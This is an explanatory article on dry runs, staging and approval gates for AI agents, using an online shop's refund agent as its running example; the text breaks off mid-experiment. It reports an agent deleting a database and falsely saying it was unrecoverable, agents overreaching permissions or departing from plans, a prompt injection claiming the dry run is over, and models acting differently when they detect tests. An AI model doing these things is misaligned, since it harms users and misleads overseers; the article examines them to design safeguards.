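# Dry runs for autonomous agents: previewing actions, staging a rollout and deciding when the evidence is enough

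## What a dry run is and the steps from proposal to production

A dry run is a rehearsal in which a system works through a task without causing its real effects. The phrase seems to come from American fire departments, whose crews practised answering calls without pumping water. Software engineers use it for commands that show what they would do and then stop. The file-copying program rsync has a dry-run option that simulates a transfer before any data moves. Now that companies let AI agents send emails, pay refunds and delete records, developers use dry runs for agents too. The agent works through a real case and prepares its actions in full, and a person looks at them before any are carried out.

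An agent here is a system built on a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts using its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The model does the planning, and the harness, which is ordinary software, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new input. The harness matters most for dry runs because the model can reach a payment system only through it. A developer who wants to hold a refund until someone has reviewed and approved it will build the checkpoint there.

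### Why sending, paying and deleting differ from drafting

A side effect is a change that an action makes outside the agent, such as a sent message, a payment or a deleted record. Looking up an order or drafting an unsent reply has no side effect. PromptQL's *How to Make an AI Wait for Human Approval Before Acting* (2026), a software vendor's guide, sorts what an agent does into four tiers: read, draft, propose and execute. Only execution has side effects and needs approval. A proposed action is one that the agent has fully composed, including its target and contents, but that nobody has carried out.

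As a running example, suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent that handles 200 cases a day. It reads each customer's message and order history, answers by email, issues refunds where the shop's policy allows them, and deletes an account in about one case in 200, or roughly once a day.

Some mistakes in these actions are harder to repair than others. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), Devvret Rishi of Rubrik said that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo. His admission deserves some weight because Rubrik sells a tool for rolling back agents' changes. The shop loses control of an email once it is sent. Whether it can undo a deletion depends on what it has kept. When Replit's coding agent deleted a database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin in July 2025, it told him that the data could not be restored, but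 saved checkpoints made it possible.

*Cordon* (2026), a paper on undoing and committing agents' work as a unit, sorts existing safeguards by when they intervene: before the agent plans, when it calls a tool, while the tool runs, just before the result leaves a protected area, or after the effect has happened. Early checks can block an action before it does damage. Later checks can inspect more of what the agent did, but they may come too late to prevent an irreversible effect. A dry run stops at or near the tool call, so it can prevent a wrong refund but can't show how the payment system would have handled a correct one.

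### Previews in ordinary software

Engineers had this problem long before language models, and some of their solutions carry over directly. HashiCorp's Terraform creates and changes computing infrastructure to match a written configuration. As HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* explains, the "plan" command compares the configuration with the real infrastructure and lists the changes needed, without making any. The "apply" command makes them. An engineer can also save a plan to a file so that "apply" carries out exactly the changes someone approved.

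A preview can become outdated before the action runs. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that if other people change the target system after an earlier preview, the final effect may differ from the one shown, and tells users to check the final plan again before applying it. In the shop, a reviewer might approve a $40 refund at three o'clock without knowing that a colleague on the phone already paid it at two. If the agent then does exactly what the reviewer approved, it pays the customer a second time.

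The original dry run in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, ran on the user's computer and never contacted the server. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) lists what this missed: checks that only the server performs, default values that the server fills in, and changes that other components make to a request on its way through. Version 1.13 moved a new kind of dry run to beta, in which the server processes the request as usual, fills in the defaults, runs the validation and returns the finished object, but does not store it. Some of the add-on checks along this path might have side effects, so the server accepts a dry-run request only if every one of them is declared to have none during a dry run.

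Even that can miss problems, because a preview can only reveal those in the steps it actually runs. According to Knative, which extends Kubernetes, its dry runs start no software and contact no external systems.

### What changes when a language model chooses the action

In Terraform, a person writes the configuration, and the preview shows what the tool will do with it. With an agent, the model also chooses the change. GitHub, the code-hosting company, makes this distinction between its conventional automated workflows, which run fixed steps written by a developer, and its agentic ones, which add an AI agent that interprets plain-language instructions. A preview of an agent's work therefore has to let reviewers check the decision as well as how it will be carried out. The next run on the same input may produce a different decision.

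*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much agents' actions vary when they repeat a task. Six models each ran 19 office-style tasks ten times, using simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation across the 1,140 runs had to come from the models. The models mostly picked the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. The arguments they passed to those tools (a date, a search phrase, the body of a message) were less consistent, at 0.69. Agreement on arguments was 0.52 for vague requests and 0.72 for better-specified tasks.

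Yagubyan regards the variation in tool arguments as benign because it did not predict failure, whereas variation in the choice and order of tools did. This is less reassuring for the shop, where the argument to the refund tool is a sum of money, than for a calendar assistant. The scoring compared only key arguments with expected patterns, so harmless rewordings passed. The models were also already old by 2026.

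*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the shop's situation, because one of its two benchmarks simulates customer service, with refunds, booking changes and cancellations. The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent attempted every task five times. Each task's score for outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded, and these scores are averaged over all the tasks.

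An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 for outcome consistency on that task. In the paper's hypothetical example, an airline agent that approves the same refund request three times out of five would score $(2 \times 0.6 - 1)^2 = 0.04$. In the experiments, outcome consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness in every model that allowed it. The most common rule violation on the customer-service benchmark was a wrong charge or refund. The benchmark had only 26 tasks after the researchers removed those with known errors, and a language model judged the violations, so the ranking of failures is probably more reliable than the exact rates.

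Because of this variability, reviewers need to distinguish two uses of a preview that they can treat as one with ordinary software. The first is deciding whether to allow a particular refund. Variability does no harm here, provided the harness stores the approved action and executes it unchanged rather than asking the model to compose it again. The second is deciding whether to trust the agent with refunds in general, for which each preview is only one sample from a range of possible behaviour. That range can also change. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that changes to prompts, tools or execution logic can alter how an agent behaves. If the shop rewrites the agent's instructions, it doesn't know how well its earlier previews reflect the agent's current behaviour.

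### The stages between a proposal and production

Teams usually move an agent into production (the live system, with real customers and money) in stages. The table shows what happens to a $40 refund at each stage.

| Stage | What happens to the refund |
|---|---|
| Report only | The agent reads the case and writes up its findings. It composes no refund. |
| Dry run | The agent composes the refund in full. The harness displays it and pays nothing. |
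| Trial target | The agent really issues the refund, but in a non-production copy of the payment system. |
| Approval gate | The refund waits in the live system until a reviewer allows or refuses it. |
| Autonomy with later audit | The agent pays the customer at once. People check some or all of the payments afterwards. |

GitHub has documented a sequence of this kind for its Agentic Workflows, which use agents for repository chores such as sorting bug reports. The product entered public preview in June 2026. Its agents have read-only permissions by default, and a separate process validates their proposed writes (GitHub, 2026). GitHub's *Safe Rollout* sets out four steps: report-only, staged, shadow evaluation and direct production writes. Staged mode is a dry run that skips every write and shows a detailed preview instead (GitHub, *Staged Mode*). Shadow evaluation uses a trial target.

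Not every workflow needs all four. GitHub considers staged mode sufficient when the main risk is a poor decision. It recommends shadow evaluation when the write operations themselves could go wrong, for example because two runs might collide, the workflow might create duplicates, or it needs the right permissions to work across repositories.

GitHub's sequence of steps has no separate approval gate, perhaps because a person already has to accept much of what these workflows produce, such as proposed code changes. Microsoft builds its Azure SRE Agent, which manages cloud infrastructure, around such a gate. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes a Review mode, in which the agent proposes an action and an administrator approves or denies it, and an Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts and then reports. Review mode requires approval only for infrastructure operations. The agent can send emails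 and post to Teams, Microsoft's chat service, without approval unless the customer adds rules for those tools. That may suit a team that maintains servers, but a shop with the same setup would let its agent write to any customer without anyone checking the message first.

A stage therefore applies to a type of action at least as much as to an agent. Mondaq's legal guide *Contracting For Effective Agentic AI Pilots* gives the example of a procurement agent that may draft purchase orders below a set sum but may not send them without human authorisation. The shop could likewise let its agent answer routine questions without review, while refunds wait for approval at a gate and deletions stay in dry run. Promotion means moving an agent, or one type of its actions, to a stage with less human review.

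Writers use "shadow" for different stages, so two companies that both report a successful "shadow" phase may have tested different things. In GitHub's "shadow evaluation", the agent makes real writes, but to a stand-in for production. A 30-day rollout plan on the developer site CurrentStack begins with a week of "shadow mode", in which the agent may make suggestions but the system may not apply them automatically. Below, shadow mode has a related but narrower meaning. The agent receives live cases and the system records its decisions, while people or an older system decide what happens. The agent leaves the live system untouched, so this is a kind of dry run on real traffic.

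### Judgement, execution and outcome

GitHub's account of its ladder distinguishes between what a workflow would do and whether the real write path behaves correctly. The first is a matter of judgement. For example, a reviewer may have to decide whether a customer qualified for a refund and whether $40 is the right amount, or whether the agent overreached, meaning it went beyond what the user asked for or authorised, by deleting the account of someone who only wanted to stop the newsletter. A dry run puts these questions in front of a reviewer, so its value depends on the reviewer. Suppose four of the day's 200 proposals are wrong and the reviewer approves all 200 unchanged. The acceptance rate, the share of proposals approved unchanged, is then 100%, while the detection rate, the share of bad proposals that the reviewer stops, is zero. The shop sees the acceptance rate on its dashboard every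 evening but cannot work out the detection rate without an independent way of knowing which proposals were bad.

A write can go wrong even when the reviewer's judgement is sound. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an approved database update that succeeds but also leaves behind a notification that nobody approved. The reviewer was right to allow the update, but the preview did not show the notification. The paper's system, EffectMatch, collects the lasting changes that an action has made within a controlled area and compares them with what the application approved, before any later step can build on them. A trial target can expose the same kind of fault earlier if the copy triggers the same notifications as the original.

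An action can also prove wrong later. A refund can look right to the reviewer and reach the correct card, but turn out weeks later to have gone to a fraudster. GitHub's *CorrectionOps* describes a routine for gathering this slower evidence. The system saves the agent's prediction at the time, collects people's later decisions about the same item, and uses the difference to revise the agent's instructions or its stage. GitHub's rollout guidance adds that teams should store predictions when the agent makes them instead of reconstructing them from logs. They should also record who made each later correction, since an edit by another automated process is weak evidence that the agent was wrong.

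All of this evidence is gathered while a person is still watching the agent, and promotion removes that person. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because its errors still have to get past a human, yet be unacceptable on its own. GitHub advises promotion to direct writes only once the evidence is strong enough, but gives no threshold. The central question is therefore what each kind of evidence, from a technical test to a month of approvals, can show about an agent before it acts unreviewed. The number of clean runs, meaning cases in which review or later checking found no failure, can't answer this alone. The shop could collect 1,400 clean runs in its first week, and only about seven of them would include a deletion.

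## How a dry run is built and where it differs from a live run

When the shop's agent decides to give a refund, the model produces a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments, in this case the refund tool, order 5512 and $40. In a live run the harness passes the call to the payment system, while in a dry run it shows the call to someone instead of sending it.

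### From tool call to stored write

The harness first has to distinguish reads from writes. The developer should label each tool in advance, because asking the model to classify its own calls would leave the decision to the component under test. Some tools can do both. For example, a tool that runs any database query the agent writes can look up an order or delete it. The cautious choice is to treat such a tool as a write, much as Kubernetes rejects a dry run unless every add-on check is declared free of side effects.

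In a dry run, reads run as usual on live data, so the agent works from the customer's real order history, but writes are stored instead of carried out. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), an account of the security design of its Agentic Workflows, describes this split. The agent reads through one server and can only queue its updates through another. After the agent exits, programs that don't use a model drop any type of write that the workflow's author did not allow, limit the number of writes, and remove secrets and unwanted content such as links. The remaining updates then go to a separate job that has permission to write.

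A queue of an agent's calls is a dry run only if the harness holds the writes until a reviewer decides whether to allow them. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that the queued calls are requests for real actions and that, depending on the configuration, the system may publish content or merge code without anyone reviewing it.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, shows the waiting stage in code. A program validates an expense claim, saves it and waits up to seven days for someone to approve it. If they do, the program processes the saved claim. Another sample sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after 24.

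Anyone copying Cloudflare's sample should change one detail. It fills the reviewer's list of pending approvals from a progress message and puts in zero as a placeholder for the amount, with a comment that the real figure would come from elsewhere. If a developer fills that in carelessly, the reviewer approves one sum and the program pays another. The preview should come from the same stored record that the program will execute. For the $40 refund, a complete record might look like this:

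| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Tool and arguments | Refund tool; order 5512; blender; $40.00; back to the original card |
| Current state | Order total $112; delivered five days ago; refunded so far $0 (read at 1:50 pm) |
| Exact change | Refunded so far goes from $0 to $40; nothing else on the order changes |
| Reason | Customer's photo shows a cracked jug; policy allows refunds for damage within 30 days |
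| Linked actions | Confirmation email, held until the payment succeeds |
| Customer's other refunds | One in the past 90 days, $15 |
| Conditions for execution | Refunded so far is still $0; approval is less than 24 hours old |
| Request number | R-20871, which the payment system will accept only once |

The harness should fill in the current state and the refund history from the shop's own records. The model writes the reason for its decision, which gives the reviewer something to check, but a fluent explanation for refunding a cracked jug does not show that the jug was cracked.

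The executing program rereads the order before paying. If a colleague has already refunded the blender, the program finds $40 refunded instead of the $0 the record requires and sends the case back. Otherwise it pays exactly the stored amount. The request number prevents a second payment if the first goes through but its confirmation is lost and the program tries again.

### Why the block sits outside the model

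The shop could take a simpler approach and instruct the agent to describe refunds but never issue them. The model would probably comply most of the time, but the refund tool would still work, so safety in every case would depend on the model following that instruction. Because the agent can handle the same case differently from one run to the next, the instruction can't guarantee that no refund is issued.

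GitHub assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, partly because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. For example, a customer could write in an email to the shop that the dry run is over. The model might then call the refund tool, but if the block is in the harness, the call still goes to the store. GitHub claims that even a fully compromised agent cannot modify a repository directly, because its job has only read permissions.

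Blocking the refund tool does not help if the agent can reach the payment system another way, such as through a web browser or a password left in a configuration file. GitHub therefore runs the agent in a closed-off container, filters its internet traffic and keeps the access keys in separate containers. It acknowledges a trade-off, since coding agents need broad access to a machine's tools and files to be useful. Separating reading from writing adds only one extra job to a workflow, according to GitHub. The incident reports covered later describe how isolation has failed in practice.

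### GitHub's staged mode

A workflow's author turns on staged mode, GitHub's dry run, with the setting `staged: true`, and previews of the agent's actions appear in the run's summary. The preview of a new issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks) shows the title, the full text, the labels and the people assigned. The preview of a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, includes the changed lines. For closing a pull request, GitHub shows only which one would be closed, and for an upload, only the files' names and sizes. The previews have no separate entry for the agent's reason, so a reviewer may have to look for it in the text or the logs.

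A team can also stage one type of output and leave the others live, because a setting on a single type overrides the general one. For example, it might preview pull requests while the agent posts real comments. This lets the team promote one type of action at a time, but the agent may then post a live comment announcing a pull request that exists only as a preview. In the shop, the equivalent is an email confirming a refund that nobody has paid.

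GitHub partly solves this by letting an agent declare that one write depends on another. If the first write is only staged, it does not count as a success, so a comment that depends on it fails instead of being posted. However, the declaration is optional and left to the agent. A shop that wanted to rely on this would do better to build the rule into the harness, so that it blocks any confirmation email without a completed payment.

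Staged mode covers GitHub's built-in outputs automatically, but teams must add support for it to their custom jobs, such as one that posts messages to Slack. GitHub sets the environment variable `GH_AW_SAFE_OUTPUTS_STAGED`, and the job's code must check it and skip the real operation. If a developer forgets the check, the job will post its message even during a dry run.

GitHub's integration with Jira, a task-tracking service, has a safer design because it needs no credentials and sends no requests in staged mode. If the shop also withheld the payment key from custom code during dry runs, a missing dry-run check would cause an error instead of a refund.

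### A gate that covers only some actions

In Microsoft's sample of Review mode for its Azure SRE Agent, the agent reports that an application is slow because of high memory usage, proposes restarting it, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and waits for a decision. This previews the restart clearly, but Review mode does not cover messages, so the agent could email people about the slowdown without asking anyone.

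Customers can close this gap with Microsoft's Tool Access Policies, which set "allow", "ask" or "deny" for each tool and override the run mode. Microsoft's Hooks run safety checks before or after particular tool calls. Customers should also check the defaults. A new agent starts with Review as its general setting, but this applies only to plans and tasks without a mode of their own, and Microsoft lists Autonomous as the default for both incident response plans and scheduled tasks.

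A mode's name is therefore not a reliable way to tell which actions it blocks. Before a trial, the shop could list everything its agent can change and test each item by calling the tool with the mode on, then checking whether anything changed in the live system.

### The world changes before the write

Refunding the same blender twice would be what security researchers call a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program acts on information that has gone out of date. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such flaws in 66 office, banking, travel and chat tasks that require at least two tool calls. They went through the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand and found that in 56 tasks, information the agent had read could go out of date before the agent acted on it.

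In the chat tasks, the average gap between the two vulnerable calls was 1.7 seconds. A seven-day approval window like the one in Cloudflare's sample is more than 300,000 times as long. Human review makes an agent's work safer in other respects, but it greatly lengthens this gap.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences with the model GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that watched for risky pairs of tools detected only 14% of the vulnerable sequences the agent planned. Combining the check and the action in a single tool was far more effective, cutting the gap between them to 0.07 seconds. With all three defences together, the share of executed runs containing a flaw fell from 12% to 8%. The paper does not explain how that 12% fits with the 55 vulnerable plans out of 66, so the improvement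 is hard to interpret.

The shop can combine the last check and the payment into one operation, though it can't include a reviewer's afternoon of work in that operation. The executing program instructs the payment system to pay $40 only if the order still shows no refund, and the system handles the check and the payment as a single step.

Agents that operate websites through a browser face the same problem on a smaller scale. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines pages that change after the agent chooses where to click but before the click lands, so that the click does something else. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that researchers found this flaw to be common and exploitable across ten open-source browser agents. A reviewer who approves a click at a certain spot on the screen therefore can't be sure what the click will do.

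If the world changes after an action is proposed, the way the action identifies its target determines whether the result is an error message or silent damage. Althoubi (2026) tested this in *Look Before You Leap* with 640 edits to 224 Python files. He defined the correct result of each edit in advance, expressed the edit in several formats, and then changed the file, for example by inserting a line above the target. When the code had moved by one line, edits addressed by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits addressed by function name changed the wrong function in 12.7% of cases even when nothing had moved, because some files contained two functions with the same name.

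Edits that quoted the code to be replaced did much better. With exact matching and a rule to refuse when more than one passage matched, they either changed the right passage or returned an error the agent could respond to. When Althoubi had the program take the first match instead, about 2% went wrong without an error. Similarly, a stored action that reads "refund the customer's latest order" may refer to a different order by the time someone approves it, while an order number such as 5512 would still refer to the same one.

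### What the agent hears after a blocked write

In a live run, the payment system responds to the agent's call with a confirmation, a refusal or an error, and the agent's next step depends on that response. In a dry run, the harness has to handle the call instead. It can end the run there, but then the reviewer doesn't see what the agent would have done next. It can reply that the request is in the queue, which is true but doesn't tell the agent the outcome. It can also return a false confirmation that the payment succeeded.

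GitHub's queue returns a receipt which, according to its documentation, confirms that the request was recorded, not that it succeeded. For new items, the queue also provides a temporary identifier, so an agent can queue a new Jira task and then a comment on it before the task exists. The identifier can stand in for a new item's name but not for information the agent needs, such as whether the customer's card is still valid.

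When a dry run blocks a write and reports an invented success, the agent can go down a path that the live run would never take. If the shop's agent is told that the $40 went through, it writes a confirmation and closes the case. If the real card had expired, the agent would have to ask for other payment details or offer store credit, and the dry run doesn't show how it would handle either. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of simulated stand-ins for real environments, warns that a confidently wrong stand-in can be worse than none. The shop could at least label everything after the first blocked write as conditional on the invented result, and run important cases twice, once with an invented success and once with an invented refusal.

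### Approving a plan is not approving the actions

Another way to handle the missing answers is to have the agent write out its whole plan and ask the reviewer to approve it. But agents often depart from the plans they write. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on tasks in web browsing, software repair and a simulated household. Each model declared a plan and then worked through the task step by step with the plan in view. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out all the checkable steps in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between.

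Oota and colleagues report that 22–45% of runs kept to the plan on three of their four benchmarks, although their detailed results include a figure of 12% for the model Gemma on software repair. On the fourth benchmark, a set of web tasks, the share was 42–68%. Agents kept to longer plans less often. In the household tasks, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, but 5–21% of those with six or seven.

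These figures are rough, because the checking program agreed only modestly with two people who judged a sample of household runs. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance from 0 for none to 1 for perfect, was 0.31 with one annotator and 0.34 with the other. The two annotators agreed with each other hardly better, at 0.35, which suggests that "following the plan" is loosely defined. An agent can also be right to depart from its plan, for example if it planned to pay a refund and then finds it already paid.

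Someone who approves a plan may be approving much less than they think. A plan that reads well is also weak evidence that the task will succeed. In the household tasks, a model's ratings of the plans were barely related to the results, with correlations no stronger than 0.18.

When software enforced the plan's structure instead of leaving it to the model, success in the household tasks rose from 48% to 92% for the best combination, which used the model DeepSeek. That method carried out several candidate plans separately and kept the best result, which is possible in a simulated kitchen but not with real refunds. A method that broke the task into subgoals reached 84%. For the shop, enforcement means storing individual actions, as in the refund record, and holding any unapproved action.

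### Faults that only real writes expose

A blocked write never reaches the systems that might reject it. GitHub's staged Jira preview needs no credentials, which makes it safe but also means it can't detect expired ones. GitHub does reject an issue with too many attachments even in staged mode, and the shop's dry run can still enforce the shop's own refund limit. But the shop's dry run won't detect that the payment account lacks permission for refunds above $100, or that the email provider starts rejecting messages after the fiftieth in an hour.

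Duplicates are harder to interpret because a dry run changes nothing that later runs can see. Suppose the customer writes twice about the blender. In a live run, the agent handling the second email would see that the first had already led to a refund. In the dry run, the order still shows $0 refunded, so the agent proposes another $40, and the reviewer sees a duplicate that might never have happened live. But if two copies of the agent picked up the two emails at the same moment in a live run, both might issue the refund. The reviewer would see the same two proposals in either case and couldn't tell whether the duplicate was harmless or a real fault.

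The shop could show each new run the writes waiting in the store. This would remove many false duplicates, but it would also give the agent information it won't have in production.

A dry run may also lack the guidance that people would give the agent during a live run. GitHub lets people steer a running agent by commenting on an issue that the system opens for this purpose. In staged mode, the system does not open the issue because doing so would be a write.

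### Small steps that add up

A reviewer who sees one action at a time can have good reasons to approve each one and still miss the harm they do together. A $40 goodwill refund is routine, but a ninth one to the same customer in a month is unusual. GitHub gives the example of an agent that floods a project with pointless issues and pull requests, all within its permissions. GitHub addresses this by capping volume, for example at three pull requests per run.

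A cap on each run does little to limit the total, because a hundred runs could each open three pull requests without breaking the rule. This is why the refund record above includes the customer's other refunds. The shop would also want the harness to enforce a daily limit on total refunds. Totals by customer and by day would still miss some combinations of actions. For example, an agent might change a customer's email address in one case and send account details to the new address in another, and a reviewer would have to see both cases together to notice the problem.

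### Models that recognise a test

The agent may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on work at the British government's AI Security Institute, describes measuring this awareness by counting how often a model mentions unprompted that it is being tested, or by asking it to tell records of tests from records of real use. If a model recognises a test and acts on that knowledge, its behaviour in the test is no longer a guide to its behaviour in production.

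Models often say they are in a test when asked. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a study of how models respond to criminal instructions, asked four models ten times each whether they were in a test. GPT 5.2 said seven times that it was and was unsure the other three. Claude Sonnet 4 consistently concluded that it was in a test, while o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly refused to engage. The transcripts suggest that the question aroused suspicion, so these numbers probably overstate how often the models would have thought of it on their own.

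It is less clear whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises the conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) added or removed thoughts about being tested in models' written reasoning, which changed how often the models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar changes in open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found effects that differed between models in both direction and size.

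The harness's replies may affect whether the agent suspects a test. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) found that its trained models were more likely to call a situation a test when a message said that someone was watching. A reply such as "dry run, no payment made" is a similar hint. A false "payment succeeded" hides the test but brings back the problem of invented answers. The shop could avoid both problems by using the reply "request recorded" before and after promotion, with the live system reporting the outcome later.

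The test case itself can also look artificial. According to the British case study, this may be unavoidable for high-stakes tasks that models rarely meet in real use. It is easier to avoid with a customer-service agent, because the shop can run the agent in shadow mode on real customer emails. The studies of misconduct put models in far more dramatic situations than a refund request for a broken blender, and they don't show how much recognizing a test would affect the handling of an ordinary refund.

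### Automated checks before a write

An automated reviewer is a model or program that allows or blocks proposed actions in place of a person. The simplest kind checks only whether an action is well formed. Althoubi built one for shell commands, the typed instructions that coding agents use to operate a computer. The reviewer checks whether a command follows the rules of the shell language, whether the program it names exists, and whether that program accepts its options. He tested it on 9,930 commands for 482 programs. Of these, 1,986 were valid examples written by people, and the rest were versions with a deliberate error.

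The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. All the false alarms came from the check on options, which relies on each program's help text and misses some valid options. The other two checks raised no false alarms and caught half of the errors by themselves. Althoubi suggests blocking a command when it fails either of those two checks and only warning when an option looks wrong. Skipping one ambiguous type of option reduced the false alarms to 7.0% without missing any more errors. A typical check takes less than 3 milliseconds.

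The benchmark differs greatly from daily use, because four in five of its commands were invalid. If only one command in a hundred were invalid, 10,000 commands would include 100 bad ones. The original checker would flag about 96 of those along with 990 good ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be real. An error rate that low may be realistic, since all 42 commands and nine edits that a Claude model composed in a small trial were valid. The trial was too small to show much about how well the checker would catch a real model's mistakes.

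Althoubi also built a cautious program for applying code edits that refuses an edit whenever its location is uncertain. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but completed only 51% of single edits to disturbed files, against 98% for a more permissive method. A team choosing such a tool would have to decide how many unnecessary refusals to accept for each silent error avoided.

These checks don't test whether an action is a good idea. Althoubi says explicitly that the checker cannot catch a valid command with a harmful effect. In the shop, such a checker could confirm that order 5512 exists and that $40 is no more than the customer paid, but it would still pass the refund if the customer had broken the blender on purpose.

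*Think Before You Act* (2026) checks proposals against a company's policy. Its system, JevAct, uses a language model in advance to turn the written policy into program code and yes-or-no questions. Before each write, the code determines what it can from the records, such as dates and amounts. A separate model then answers questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for a cancellation. If the system finds a violation, it discards the proposal and sends the agent an explanation of the problem, and the agent tries again.

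The experiments compared agents with and without JevAct on simulated customer service. With JevAct, the share of telecom support tasks solved in all three attempts rose for all eight models, by 16.9 percentage points on average. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent without the gate, the share rose from 74.6% to 82.5%. On airline bookings and cancellations, which are closer to the shop's refunds, the share rose for four of six models and fell for two. That benchmark has only 50 tasks, so one task changes a score by two percentage points.

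Part of the benefit may come from making the agent think again. With gpt-oss-120b, random flags helped as much as real ones. But in one trial with GPT-4.1 on the airline tasks, flagging every write once without checking it left success unchanged at 50%, compared with 72% for the full system and 68% for the program code alone. The gain on telecom tasks disappeared when the researchers used a different model to play the customer.

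After rejecting two attempts at a write, JevAct carries out the agent's next proposal without checking it, so that the gate can't block the agent indefinitely. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but a shop handling real money should send a twice-rejected refund to a person. Of 101 incorrect writes that the researchers examined, 42 passed every policy question, because the questions cover what the company permits, not what the customer wanted. For example, a refund may be permissible even though the customer asked for a new blender.

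### What a trial target repairs

A trial target lets the agent's writes happen somewhere harmless. GitHub's *TrialOps* describes a command that creates a temporary private repository, runs the workflow, and lets the agent open real issues and pull requests there. By default, the command gives the workflow the name of the team's own repository but sends its output to the temporary one. It can also copy the real repository's contents for the agent to analyse, and can repeat a run several times to show how much the results vary.

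This command has its own dry-run option, which shows what a trial would do without running the workflow, so the agent composes nothing and there are no proposed actions to review. Another option, `--repo`, runs the trial directly in any repository the user names and creates real issues there, so one wrong argument can turn a trial into a live run.

For the shop, a trial target would be a copy of its order system connected to a test version of the payment service. The test service responds to the agent's refund call, so no one has to invent a response. When the agent handles the customer's second email, it finds the refund from the first, and if two copies of the agent act at once, the team can see whether both issue the refund. A trial target helps even more with deletions. The team can delete a copied account and see what else disappears, such as invoices the shop has to keep for its tax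 records. A preview of the delete command alone would not have shown this.

The copy is useful only to the extent that it resembles the original. Its access rights and rate limits may be more generous, and a test payment service won't reproduce every reason a real bank might decline a payment. Its records also start to go out of date as soon as it is made. GitHub advises teams to keep the trial target thin and disposable and to keep treating production as the source of truth. The agent may also recognize that it is working in a copy if the customers have names like "Test User 7".

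A trial target also has no customers, so a dry run can't show how they would react to the agent's actions. No customer will reply to the confirmation email to say they had asked for a replacement instead of a refund, or discover that the agent pays $40 to anyone who sends a photo of a cracked jug. Whoever reviews the proposal still has to judge whether the refund was the right decision.

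## Experiments on whether reviewers catch harmful proposals

The shop can't work out its reviewers' detection rate from daily work alone. Experimenters can measure one, because they write the bad proposals themselves.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest such experiment tested users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which in manual mode asks for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how 1,053 paid professional testers used this mode for coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so an approval did no damage.

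The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the company's automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers stopped only six that the reviewer had allowed.

By these counts, adding the testers to the automated reviewer would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The automated reviewer let 116 commands through, and the testers stopped six of them. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the automated reviewer's.

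Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, stopping about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit may explain the drop, but people who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt more often than careful readers do. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers each figure is based on or whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized. Fatigue can explain only part of the problem, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

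The vendor ran this study itself and published it to support its decision to make automated review the default. The testers had no project of their own at risk. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what, which might have made them more careful than usual or more eager to finish the coding task. The published results don't include how many harmless commands the testers refused or how many the automated reviewer blocked in the same sessions. A reviewer that blocked everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands, so the 89% is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. The company published a false-alarm rate separately, based on its own employees' work.

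### Everyday errands and unrequested extras

People did far better in an experiment with everyday errands. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) analysed the decisions of 113 US residents from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, from sorting the inbox to catching a flight. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven were overreach, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, reading the user's private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

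One group of 34 people decided whether to allow each action. For another 44, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The remaining 35 first set standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each kind they chose whether the assistant should go ahead automatically, ask first or never do it.

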